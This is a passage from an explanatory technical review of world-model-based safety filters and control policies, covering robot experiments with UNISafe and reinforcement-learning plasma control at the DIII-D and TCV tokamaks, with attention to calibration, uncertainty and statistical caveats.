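The margin of an imagined state then becomes min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. Because a state's value depends on the lowest margin from that point on, one unfamiliar step lowers the value of every earlier state from which the robot cannot avoid it, so the fallback policy learns to turn away before reaching unfamiliar states. If even the fallback's action is too unfamiliar, the robot can halt and wait for a person. In the Jenga experiment, a block of a new colour did not cause a halt, but much larger changes to the scene did.

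UNISafe's pessimism has precedents in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset without further practice. In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the world model's uncertainty. The same year Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced MOReL, which sends the agent to a permanent, heavily penalised state whenever an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. UNISafe uses a similar threshold. MOPO and MOReL each train a policy to maximise total reward on one task, so a large reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty. UNISafe instead produces a filter that can be applied to any policy.

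### A car, three blocks and a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on the car, which had to avoid a strip of forbidden ground, using a dataset of 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the strip. Because the filter had no examples of failure, it could only use unfamiliarity as evidence of danger. It correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 0.94. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and when the researchers raised it by 0.3, the filter correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

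This test favours the method because the unfamiliar area was also the forbidden one. In a second test, the obstacle was in the middle of the arena, and the unfamiliar area outside the arena was safe. The uncertainty penalty would have penalised the car for going there, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch the penalty off in that area. A robot outside a simulator usually doesn't have this information.

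The second test used data from 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The car then started from 181 safe positions facing the obstacle. UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of these starts, and the older filter in 63%. With no random drives in the data, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.84, while the older filter's was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97. UNISafe's advantage is therefore largest when the data contain few failures, as they do when dangers are rare.

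In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories, and the tests covered 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Older filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
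| UNISafe, with both kinds of uncertainty combined | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The variant in the last row uses a measure that does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It had the fewest failures, but it completed fewer tasks safely than the policy with no filter. A robot that never moved would have no failures, so the failure rate means little without the other columns. Standard UNISafe overrode about 38% of the policy's actions, compared with 7% for the older filter.

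In a harder version of the task, with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the older filter and 22% with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues also tried a MOPO-style penalty without a filter, using LOMPO, a similar method for camera images. The resulting policy failed in 63% of attempts at the standard task. Adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%, but left 33% of attempts unfinished.

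The third experiment used a real arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The training data contained 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 150 random movements that never touched the tower, and 90 failures. The data covered only a few of the ways a tower can fall. Seo and colleagues took 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower and replayed them through each filter. The tower still fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the older filter, even though they had set a stricter threshold on V to help the older filter intervene.

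These replays show that UNISafe can stop a bad sequence of actions on real hardware. They do not measure false alarms, because every sequence was known to fail and a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. In separate trials, a person operating the arm could still tilt and pull blocks carefully, but Seo and colleagues give no figures for this. They used the same arrangement of blocks throughout, and say that the filter can detect when a tower's arrangement is very different but cannot reliably protect that tower.

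### What the threshold does not guarantee

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms, so the filter will seldom mistake familiar steps for unfamiliar ones. It doesn't limit how many dangerous steps will score below the threshold, because the calibration data contain no examples of unfamiliar steps. If the delivery robot's 30 held-out trips all took place on dry floors, calibrating on them would set the rate of false alarms on dry floors, but the puddle might still score just below ε.

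Even the false-alarm rate is approximate when the calibration set is small. The 90% figure is an average over all the sets of 30 trajectories that the researchers might have collected. The true share of new trajectories that meet the condition varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

Calibration can instead limit missed dangers. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this for a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random position. They recorded pushes that had led to a collision and set the threshold so that the filter would accept a dangerous push with at most 2% probability. All three designs they compared came close to that figure.

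One filter reads the planner's latent state. It refused 30% of safe pushes and still accepted 15% of those that would cause a collision with the block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model had not kept its position in the latent state. Most collisions were with walls, so the overall rate of accepted collisions stayed near 2% and hid this failure. Another filter, which uses a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels, accepted 2.9% of block collisions and refused 16% of safe pushes. The planner reached 72% of its goals with this filter, compared with 39% with the first.

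This kind of calibration requires at least 1/δ − 1 examples of the danger for a miss rate of δ. A 2% miss rate requires 49 examples. The delivery robot meets a puddle at the top of the stairs once in a million steps, so it would need about 49 million steps to collect that many. Mootz and colleagues had 598 dangerous pushes because one random push in six was dangerous.

### Confident errors on familiar ground

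The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a car, using networks trained on 1,500 ordinary trajectories. They then added a slippery zone that increased the car's speed by half. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car collided with an obstacle. Each network had learned from the same ordinary driving and predicted ordinary driving in the slippery zone. Disagreement depends only on the networks' inputs, so it doesn't rise on a slippery floor that looks the same as a dry one.

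The type of latent world model that UNISafe uses has a related problem. Berger and colleagues ran such models for 50 steps in four simulated tasks. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, even as the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The rollouts appear to be drawn back towards well-supported regions of the latent space, as with the jumping car.

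UNISafe's value function depends on the worst moment in a predicted trajectory, so if the first unfamiliar step exceeds the threshold, a later drop in disagreement does not cancel the warning. It does not protect against an error that builds up over many steps if each step stays below the threshold.

Sometimes the camera cannot show the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, simulated a wheeled robot on a hot plate. In ordinary colour images, the robot looks burnt only after it leaves the plate. A fallback policy trained on these images learned to stop the robot on the plate, where the images would not show a failure. With an infrared camera, which shows heat directly, the policy drove the robot off the plate. More rollouts of the colour model would not have helped, because its failure labels depended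 on what the camera could detect.

Randomness can also lead UNISafe to allow dangerous actions. UNISafe deliberately leaves aleatoric uncertainty out of u, and its value function uses the average predicted outcome. Suppose a push has an equal chance of leading to a state with a value of 0.5 or −0.3. The average is 0.1, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 allows the push, although it leads to failure half the time.

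In a follow-up, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained a second network to find the worst outcome that is still plausible. Conformal prediction limits how far this network can depart from the world model's prediction, so that the filter does not react to impossible accidents. On a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, their filter had a failure rate of 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for a filter that used averages. On a real arm, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

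### The cost of avoiding the unfamiliar

Cao and Bansal also tried UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They introduced mismatches between the world model and the simulation, such as delayed camera images. With these mismatches, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods they compared, but it often left the task unfinished because the measured uncertainty kept crossing the threshold and triggering the fallback policy, which stalled the arm. They suspect that complicated contact between objects makes disagreement more common than it was with the toy car.

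Stopping the arm is safer than breaking a vase, but the robot also stops learning because it never collects the data that would correct the filter. The same thing happens when a policy wrongly avoids a safe corridor.

Nakamura and colleagues trained a car's world model on trajectories that contained no right turns. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The error was on the safe side, but a car that obeyed the filter would never have reached a state where it could discover that right turns work.

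Seo and colleagues suggest also using this measure of uncertainty as a reward for exploring, to improve the world model. This conflicts with treating uncertainty as a sign of danger unless the robot has a harmless place to explore, and someone has to tell it which places are harmless.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

A robot can also test its world model while it works, by comparing each prediction with what happens next. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) does this with DreamerV3, a widely used method that trains a policy inside a latent world model. At every time step, the program predicts the next 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, it averages the difference between the predictions and the sensor readings. If the difference is too large, the robot could make an emergency stop.

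A 50% increase in gravity brought a simulated walking figure to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. Tripling the gear ratio of a simulated arm's elbow joint more than doubled the average error. Hitting a real 600-gram quadcopter in flight with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error, which disappeared once the quadcopter regained its balance.

This check can detect a fault even when every network in an ensemble would have agreed on the wrong prediction. However, Domberg and Schildbach found that noise in the overall average hid some changes that were often visible in individual readings. They also stress that an error does not directly measure danger. A car can easily correct for being slightly further along its lane than predicted, but the same error sideways is more serious.

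The larger weakness is that the warning can come late. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the program needs 1.6 seconds to complete a 16-step comparison, and the delivery robot would travel 1.6 metres in that time. The walking figure's error rose while the figure was falling, which is too late to prevent the first fall.

Cao and Bansal's own filter shortens the delay by comparing the predicted and observed latent states after every step. It uses recent errors to set the size of a region around the next prediction, then takes the lowest value V in that region. The region is small when the predictions are accurate, so the filter behaves much like the older one. As errors grow, the region expands and the fallback policy takes over sooner. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

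They then compared four filters on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded attempts. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many of the failures, because the jerk was both an unfamiliar action and a source of prediction error. When the filters received delayed camera images, the ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

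Disagreement can warn the robot before it acts, but the robot can measure prediction error only after it has met the problem. Cao and Bansal accept that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It worked on the slippery floor because the car still had room to turn. If the puddle starts half a metre from the top of the stairs, the delivery robot cannot measure an error until one step later, when it has 40 centimetres left, and it needs 50 to stop even on a dry floor.

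## Avoiding plasma instabilities in the DIII-D fusion device

An early warning helps only if some action can still prevent the harm. At DIII-D, a fusion research device in San Diego, a policy trained inside a world model lost its plasma even though the model had forecast the instability. Two less cautious policies trained the same way kept their plasmas stable to the planned end.

### How a torn magnetic field ends a discharge

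A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold hydrogen so hot that its nuclei can fuse and release energy. At these temperatures, electrons break away from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, whose charged particles follow the magnetic field lines. The lines wind around the ring on nested surfaces, and heat leaks only slowly from one surface to the next. DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States, holds a plasma for several seconds in each run, called a discharge or shot.

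In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect into separate structures called magnetic islands. This often starts on the surface where a field line goes twice around the ring the long way and once the short way before closing on itself. Heat crosses an island quickly, which flattens the pressure there and removes an electric current that the pressure difference had been driving. Losing that current makes the island grow.

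A magnetic island at first rotates with the plasma. In *A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes*, Benjamin, Rea and colleagues (2025) describe how drag slows the island until it locks in place and grows faster. When chains of islands overlap, the magnetic field becomes chaotic and the plasma collapses in what is called a disruption. Locked islands account for 18% of disruptions at DIII-D.

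DIII-D can keep working after a disruption, but ITER, a much larger tokamak that 35 nations are building, may not. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. Operators cannot avoid disruptions simply by keeping the pressure low, because a reactor needs high pressure to produce useful power.

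### Practising one step at a time

Seo and colleagues wanted a policy that would raise the plasma's pressure without causing tearing. (Their lead author, Jaemin Seo, is not the Seo of UNISafe.) They used a world model that Seo, Conlin and colleagues had described a year earlier in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*. Its inputs are five measured profiles of the plasma, such as temperature and rotation at 33 points from centre to edge, and proposed settings for the heating beams, the magnets and the plasma's shape. It predicts the normalised pressure β_N (the plasma's pressure relative to the strength of the magnetic field) and a "tearability" T between 0 and 1, both 25 milliseconds ahead.

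The model does not predict the next set of profiles, so it cannot use its own output as its next input. Every imagined rollout therefore lasts one step. In training, a program drew a real plasma state at random from past experiments, the policy chose the total beam power and the triangularity (how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is), and the world model predicted the result. The reward was

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

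where k is a threshold that the researchers choose.

With k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, the reward is 2.3 when T is 0.49 and −0.01 when T is 0.51. Crossing the threshold removes the whole reward for pressure, which is far more than the policy could gain by raising the pressure slightly. Above the threshold, the reward still increases as T falls, so the policy can learn to bring T back down.

SMBPO needed a large penalty because a failure could be many steps away. This reward avoids that delay because T includes the expected harm in the next step's reward. The short horizon is long enough only if T rises well before the plasma tears.

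### Six discharges

The team tested the policies under conditions that imitate ITER's planned operation, in which the beams give the plasma little rotation and tearing easily leads to disruption.

| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy with k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
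| 193280 | Policy with k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | Policy with k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193282 | Policy, with added microwave heating | Fault in the current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

The world model, run on the recordings of discharge 193273, forecast the tearing 200 milliseconds (eight steps) in advance. The policy with k at 0.5 kept T just under its threshold and achieved more pressure over time than the stable conventional discharge. The policy with k at 0.7 pushed the pressure harder in the first 3.5 seconds, after which T stayed near 0.7. The fault in discharge 193282 was unrelated to the policy. T jumped above the threshold and the policy brought it back down, but the plasma had too little current left to survive.

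### The failure of the most cautious policy

The policy with k at 0.2 kept T below 0.2 for five seconds. The world model then forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy called for less beam power, but the power was already at its lower limit. Engineers had set that limit because a plasma with too little heating drops out of the high-confinement mode, in which it holds its heat well. The policy had been trained without this limit.

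Of the four conditions for protection, only the last one clearly failed here. The world model predicted the danger and the policy responded to it, but the response had no effect. (The lead time over the tearing itself was probably shorter than 300 milliseconds, because an island takes time to cause a disruption. In 193273 it took half a second.)

Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on which actions the machine will carry out. During training, the policy could always escape danger by cutting the beams, so a plasma at low power looked safe. The real device did not allow this. The delivery robot would have the same problem if its policy had learned to stop within half a metre and a technician then halved its braking force to protect the parcels. It would predict the fall and brake as hard as it could from half a metre away, but still fall down the stairs.

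The more cautious policy, with a low threshold, did worse because it cut the power so often that it frequently reached the lower limit and could cut no further. The policy with k = 0.5 still had some room to cut. Lower pressure is also not always safer, and Seo and colleagues found that more beam power reduces the predicted risk in some plasma states.

Adding the limit to the training probably wouldn't be enough. The reward covers only the next 25 milliseconds, so a plasma with T at 0.19 gets the same reward whether it has plenty of power left to cut or none. To learn the value of this reserve, a policy needs rollouts long enough to include the moment when it runs out.

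### How much the discharges can show

The experiment has one reported discharge per threshold under the main conditions, and tearing depends partly on chance. An island usually needs a seed, a brief magnetic disturbance large enough to start it, and the seed is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. *The onset distribution of rotating m,n = 2,1 tearing modes*, which covers more than 13,000 DIII-D discharges, found that islands of the kind described above start at random and, in many operating conditions, at a nearly constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. *Root Cause of Disruptive NTMs in DIII-D ITER Baseline Scenario Plasma* reports the same pattern for conditions like those of the policy tests, and attributes most disruptive tearing there to flattening of the plasma's rotation profile.

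Two of the world model's own test shots, discharges 193207 and 193208, had almost identical settings, but only the first tore. If each of the three policies had an even chance of surviving, whatever its threshold, exactly one would fail in three sessions out of eight. The results are therefore weak evidence that 0.5 is a better threshold than 0.2. The explanation for the failure is stronger because it rests on a recorded limit rather than a comparison between shots, but the claim that less power would have saved the plasma comes from the world model.

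Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge counts for more than usual because it contains many control decisions. Those decisions are reasonable evidence of whether the policy does what it is rewarded for, but they provide little evidence of how often it prevents disruptions, since a plasma can disrupt only once. Seo and colleagues also report that all but one of the session's earlier discharges disrupted, while only two disrupted after the policy took over. But the earlier group includes discharges that developed tearing instabilities before the policy had started, while the later group contains only plasmas that had survived their opening phase.

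The low values of T are the world model's estimates, and the policy was trained to lower them, so the policy could have produced the same curve by exploiting errors in the model. The magnetic sensor readings are better evidence, because they showed no large instability in the two successful runs.

T is also not a probability, even though it runs from 0 to 1. In shot 193211 it was close to 1 for about 1,300 milliseconds, or 52 steps, before the plasma tore. If the chance of tearing had been 10% per step, a plasma would last that long about once in 240 attempts. Seo and colleagues' earlier paper attributes the delay to the missing seed. Their training method probably also inflates T. Unstable moments were scarce in the data, so the researchers repeated them until there were as many unstable examples as stable ones. This raised the model's score for ranking unstable moments above stable ones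 from 0.887 to 0.907, where 1 is perfect, but a model trained on an even mixture overestimates the chance of a rare event. If 2% of the original examples were unstable, a T of 0.5 would correspond to a real chance of about 2%. A threshold on T can still work, but it needs tuning on the real device, where each test risks a disruption.

### A familiar danger

The 2023 paper describes its tearing data as "highly imbalanced" but does not give the share of discharges with tearing. The best available figure is from *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025), which counted tearing in 1,476 of 6,050 DIII-D discharges (24%) from an overlapping period. If the share was similar among the 8,505 discharges used for the world model, about 2,000 of them had tearing.

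So tearing was rare among individual moments but common among discharges, and it was the normal outcome in the conditions of the policy tests. The policy's discharges also lay within the range of the training data. The experiment therefore tests whether a world model can help a policy avoid a danger with thousands of recorded examples, but not whether the method would work for a danger like the delivery robot's puddle.

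The base rate also affects how useful an alarm is. Benjamin and colleagues report that the predictor built by Farre-Kaga's team catches 90% of tearing events with a 20% false-alarm rate. If both rates apply per discharge and 24% of discharges tear, about three alarms in five are correct. If only one discharge in a thousand tore, the same predictor would raise more than 200 false alarms for every correct one, and a policy that acted on every alarm would rarely reach high pressure.

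### Later experiments at DIII-D

*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Capone et al., 2025) uses a world model that predicts the next plasma state, so it can produce rollouts of a whole discharge. A failure classifier estimates when tearing would start in each rollout. The team used the rollouts to choose where to aim microwave heating before each shot, rather than to train a policy.

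The rollouts were too unreliable to use alone. Repairs, failed equipment and impurities left over from earlier experiments change how the device behaves, and there is too little data to retrain a neural network in the few minutes between shots. A second, simpler statistical model therefore learned to predict the world model's errors. If the rollouts predict four seconds of stability but similar shots tore 1.5 seconds earlier than predicted, the corrected estimate is closer to 2.5 seconds. The method also favours heating patterns whose results are uncertain, because it learns most from those. UNISafe avoids uncertain actions, but DIII-D can tolerate a torn plasma, so the method can learn from one.

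The team counted four successes in eight shots. Of 61 similar past discharges, 47 had torn, a success rate of 23%. At that rate, eight shots would include four or more successes about 9% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. Sonker and colleagues also say there were too few shots for statistical significance.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe a different method used in the same series of shots. Their predictor estimates the risk of tearing during the discharge, and a fixed rule aims microwaves at the surface where islands form, to replace the missing current. The rule re-aims the first microwave source when the risk passes 10% and the second at 20% (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*). The reference shot tore at 2.7 seconds, and the team reports that re-aiming prevented tearing in three later shots under the same conditions. The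 predictor was wrong about two shots with a lower plasma current, in which a different instability triggered the tearing. Its inputs did not include the magnetic signals that would have revealed that instability.

The two teams disagree about the outcomes of three shots. Sonker's team lists 199605 and 199606 as torn and 199599 as saved, while Farre-Kaga's team lists the reverse. Both count 199607 as a success, one for heating chosen in advance and the other for heating re-aimed during the shot. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) then found signs of renewed tearing in 199607 at 3.4 seconds. The teams may disagree partly because they draw the line between a small disturbance and a tear in different places. Recognition, the third condition, is evidently harder than a single label for each discharge suggests.

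Other work at DIII-D concerns the condition in which the cautious policy failed. The control system that now runs these programs checks every command against fixed limits. If a sensor fails or two programs send conflicting commands, it sends no new command. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a planned shutdown of the plasma could become the default response. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) presents a controller that adjusts the remaining microwave sources when others fail during a shot.

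Benjamin and colleagues consider the proof of concept on DIII-D complete, but point out that neutrons and cost will limit a power plant's sensors, and that strong magnetic fields, dense plasma and cost will limit its means of control. A plant also cannot produce 2,000 torn plasmas to learn from, so its world model would have to rely on data from other machines and predict beyond its training data, a problem researchers have studied at the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Benjamin and colleagues would rather use machine learning on data from many tokamaks to find operating conditions in which tearing does not start.

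## Testing a plasma model beyond its data at the TCV tokamak

The builders of a large tokamak plan to start with weak plasmas and work up to stronger ones in steps. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, tried one such step on a small tokamak in Lausanne. They trained a world model on a few hundred pulses and used it to plan how to shut the plasma down. Then they raised the plasma's electric current by about 20%, to conditions in which TCV had no recorded shutdown, and forecast the result before running the shots. (This is a different team from the one behind the survey *Towards Safe World Models*.)

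### Why switching off is dangerous

A tokamak drives an electric current through its plasma, and the current helps confine it. Operators raise the current, hold it steady for the main part of the pulse, and then lower it in a phase called the rampdown. A plasma that ends with little current and heat does no harm. Chu (2025), in *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants*, reports that Allen Wang, the study's lead author, reserves the word "disruption" for a plasma that ends at high energy.

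The rampdown often brings the plasma closer to its limits. One of these is the density limit, which physicists estimate with the Greenwald fraction,

f = nπa²/I,

where n is the density, a is the plasma's minor radius (half its width) and I is the current. A value of 1 marks the approximate limit. If the current halves while the density and the width stay the same, f doubles. Particles leave the plasma slowly, so an operator who cuts the current too fast runs into the limit, and one who waits keeps a dangerous plasma going for longer.

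Higher performance makes this harder. At the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%, and most disruptions in that campaign happened while operators were ending the pulse.

### Known equations with learned gaps

The world model of Wang and colleagues is a neural state-space model, a set of equations for how the plasma's state changes over time, in which neural networks fill in the terms that physicists cannot calculate well. The equation for the stored energy W is

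dW/dt = −W/τ + I²·N₁ − nV·N₂ + P.

The first term is the heat that leaks out, and τ, the confinement time, is roughly how long the plasma keeps its heat. The second term is the heat from the current. The third is the energy lost as radiation, where V is the plasma's volume. P is the heating power that the operators add. N₁ and N₂ are outputs of a neural network. A similar equation tracks the number of particles.

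Physicists have long described the confinement time τ with power laws, which multiply together the current, the density, the heating power and measures of the plasma's shape, each raised to some power. The model keeps that form and learns the powers from data. A network then multiplies the result by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, so it can change a confinement time of 20 milliseconds to anything from 15 to 25. Once the model has the energy and the density, it uses ordinary formulas to calculate the Greenwald fraction and two other quantities that matter for stability. A separate network predicts how fast the plasma would drift up or down if nothing held it.

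This structure reduces the data the model needs because the equations already specify that energy is conserved, that added power heats the plasma, and that f rises as the current falls. An unstructured network would have to learn these relations from examples, and nothing would ensure that its predictions followed them at currents rare in those examples. In the structured model, raising the current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes (kA) multiplies the I² in the heating term by 1.47 without any new data, although N₁ might still be wrong at the higher current.

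Unstructured models of plasma usually need thousands of pulses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) used about 18,000 pulses from the DIII-D tokamak to train a recurrent network that covers only the steady phase. Wang told Chu that a plain neural network would need "an ungodly amount of data" to learn the subtle changes in a hot plasma.

Comparisons between data sets from different machines and tasks are weak evidence, though, and the TCV paper does not report how an unstructured network would have done with the same pulses. It does report that, with so little data, predictions improved when the researchers gave the effect of the high-confinement mode its own term, although a network could in principle have learned that effect by itself.

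The structure also restricts what the model can represent. It can account for an effect missing from the equations, such as that of a magnetic island, only through the corrections, and the correction to τ stays within its limits however far the real plasma departs from the power law.

### Three hundred pulses, five of them relevant

The researchers took the 442 most recent TCV pulses with suitable measurements and an at least partly complete rampdown. They trained the model on 311 and kept 131 for validation. Only five pulses came from the high-performance regime of interest, with a normalised pressure above 2 and a density near the limit, and none of the five completed its rampdown.

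Training starts the model from the initial state of a recorded rampdown and simulates the whole rampdown using the recorded actions. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total error between the predictions and the measurements. Unlike SMBPO's one-step training, this penalises drift over a whole rollout. In a second stage, the TCV team retrained only the confinement laws, using 44 pulses with currents of at most 200 kA.

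On the 131 validation pulses, the model's errors for most quantities stayed within tens of percent over a full rampdown, even in cases close to the worst 5%. Some errors within that worst 5% were large, and the researchers want to investigate them. They had too few low-current pulses to set any aside for checking the second stage.

### A schedule that works for many possible plasmas

The first test of this approach was entirely in simulation. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024), Wang, So and colleagues studied the planned SPARC tokamak in the United States, whose main scenario has a current of 8.7 million amperes. They generated 481 rampdowns with an existing simulator, RAPTOR, and trained a simpler hybrid model on 336 of them. Reinforcement learning inside the hybrid model produced a policy that chose each action based on the state of the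 plasma. In RAPTOR, the policy lowered the current while mostly staying within eight limits that the user could set.

The researchers also optimised a fixed schedule, which sets every action in advance regardless of what the plasma does. It did about as well as the policy in the hybrid model, but in RAPTOR it broke one limit by a significant margin near the end. The policy, which could adjust its actions, largely avoided this. Because RAPTOR had also supplied the training data, the result shows that the method can transfer to a more detailed simulator, but not whether it can transfer to a real machine.

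For TCV, the researchers nevertheless chose the fixed schedule. People can inspect a schedule and run it through other simulators before a shot, which is much harder with a network that reacts in real time. This policy receives only the time as input and sets the current, the heating from particle beams, and the plasma's width and elongation (its height relative to its width).

Its reward is a sum of penalties. Every step before the plasma reaches 40 kA and 0.5 kJ incurs a small time penalty, which is larger while the current and energy are high. The penalty for crossing a soft limit is 200 times the basic time penalty, and the penalty for crossing a hard limit is 50 times the soft-limit penalty. For the Greenwald fraction, the soft limit is 0.8 and the hard limit is 1. The model predicts quantities that tend to precede disruptions, not disruptions themselves, and the researchers meet the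 condition of recognition by setting the limits.

A schedule that cannot react has to work for a range of plasmas. Each simulated rampdown started from slightly different conditions, half of them in the high-confinement mode and half in the ordinary one, and used different values for the uncertain parts of the physics. For example, the confinement time varied by a factor with a standard deviation of 7.5%, and the radiated power by a factor with a standard deviation of 50%. The researchers based some of these ranges on the model's past errors and guessed others. The model can simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics processor, so the search could test each schedule on many possible plasmas.

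The search penalised a schedule only if its probability of crossing a given limit exceeded 5%. Wang and colleagues expected a schedule that had to be safe in every sampled case to be very slow, which carries its own risks. The most cautious policy at DIII-D had problems for a related reason.

Unlike UNISafe, the TCV method proceeds into uncertain conditions, using a plan that should work across the whole plausible range. This suits a plasma, which has to end eventually, but it protects only against uncertainties that someone has identified in advance.

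### Nine shots

The experiment began with two unoptimised rampdowns, followed by nine shots with the new method. Along the way, the team retrained the model and redesigned the schedules four times, each time in under ten hours of computing.

| Shots | Current | Shutdown plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | 140 kA | Not optimised | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | 140 kA | First optimised schedule | Reached the targets, then disrupted |
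| 81741, 81745 | 140 kA | Shots spent on a software fault | Fault not yet fixed |
| 81751 | 140 kA | Fault fixed | Lost vertical control and disrupted |
| 81830 | 140 kA | Gap errors added to the simulations | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82875, 82876 | 140 kA | Redesigned schedules | Ended below 40 kA, faster than the baseline |
| 82877, 82878 | 170 kA | Predict-first test | Ended below 40 kA |

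In shot 81635 the plasma strayed from its planned position and shape because of an old term in the control software, proportional to 1/I² and unrelated to the world model. A low-level software problem also made the current jump at the very end of shot 81830, and the researchers counted that shot as ending at the lowest current it had reached.

Shot 81751 is the most instructive failure. A plasma that is taller than it is wide tends to drift up or down, and the control system has to push it back faster than the drift grows, or the plasma hits the wall. Under the planned schedule, the drift's growth rate was tolerable as long as the plasma was exactly in position. In the real shot, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly wrong, and the growth rate rose tenfold.

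The model already had this gap as an input, but the simulated rampdowns held it at its planned value. The problem was therefore probably that the simulations never reached the dangerous states (the second condition), rather than that the model predicted them wrongly. After the accident, the researchers added random gap errors to the simulations. The search then found schedules that shrank the plasma less and so kept it closer to the outer wall, which helps stabilise it.

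Shot 82875 had similar gap errors, and its growth rate hardly changed. With no gap error, the failed schedule was more stable than the newer one, so a search that ignored errors would tend to favour it. The researchers checked this with the physics calculation that the growth-rate network approximates. With errors of 1.5 centimetres in the plasma's minor radius, the newer schedule had lower growth rates almost throughout.

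The delivery robot's planner could make the same mistake if its imagined rollouts always placed the robot in the exact centre of the corridor. It might choose a fast path past the stairs that is safe only if the robot never drifts sideways, and the rollouts would not reveal the danger, however accurate the model was. The TCV researchers added the missing uncertainty only after a real plasma had hit the wall, an impact that a small machine can tolerate.

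### How strong the statistics are

Wang and colleagues compared their shots with the five earlier high-performance rampdowns using the Mann–Whitney test. The test ranks all the shots together and gives the probability of an order at least this lopsided if the method made no difference. The table gives these probabilities with and without the two shots taken up by the software fault.

| Measured at the end of the plasma | Without the two shots | With them |
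|---|---|---|
| Stored energy | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Current | 0.024 | 0.12 |

Comparing each of the seven new shots with each of the five old ones gives 35 pairs. The published p-values are consistent with a one-sided test in which the new shot ended with less energy in 34 pairs and less current in 30. The improvement in energy is clear, but the improvement in current depends on leaving out two shots. Leaving them out is reasonable because the fault lay in other software, and Wang and colleagues report the results both with and without them.

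They also urge caution about the whole test. The samples are small, and a tokamak changes from week to week with the condition of its walls, so shots from different days are not strictly comparable. Rea (2026), one of the paper's authors, repeated the caution in a June 2026 lecture, *AI-accelerated fusion*, saying that "some skepticism is important" when the statistics are not overwhelming.

The test also doesn't show which part of the method was responsible for the result. Reinforcement learning found simple schedules, which all cut the beam power quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers suspect that an expert with access to the same fast world model could have found similar ones. If so, the world model mattered more here than the learning algorithm.

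### Forecasting before the shot

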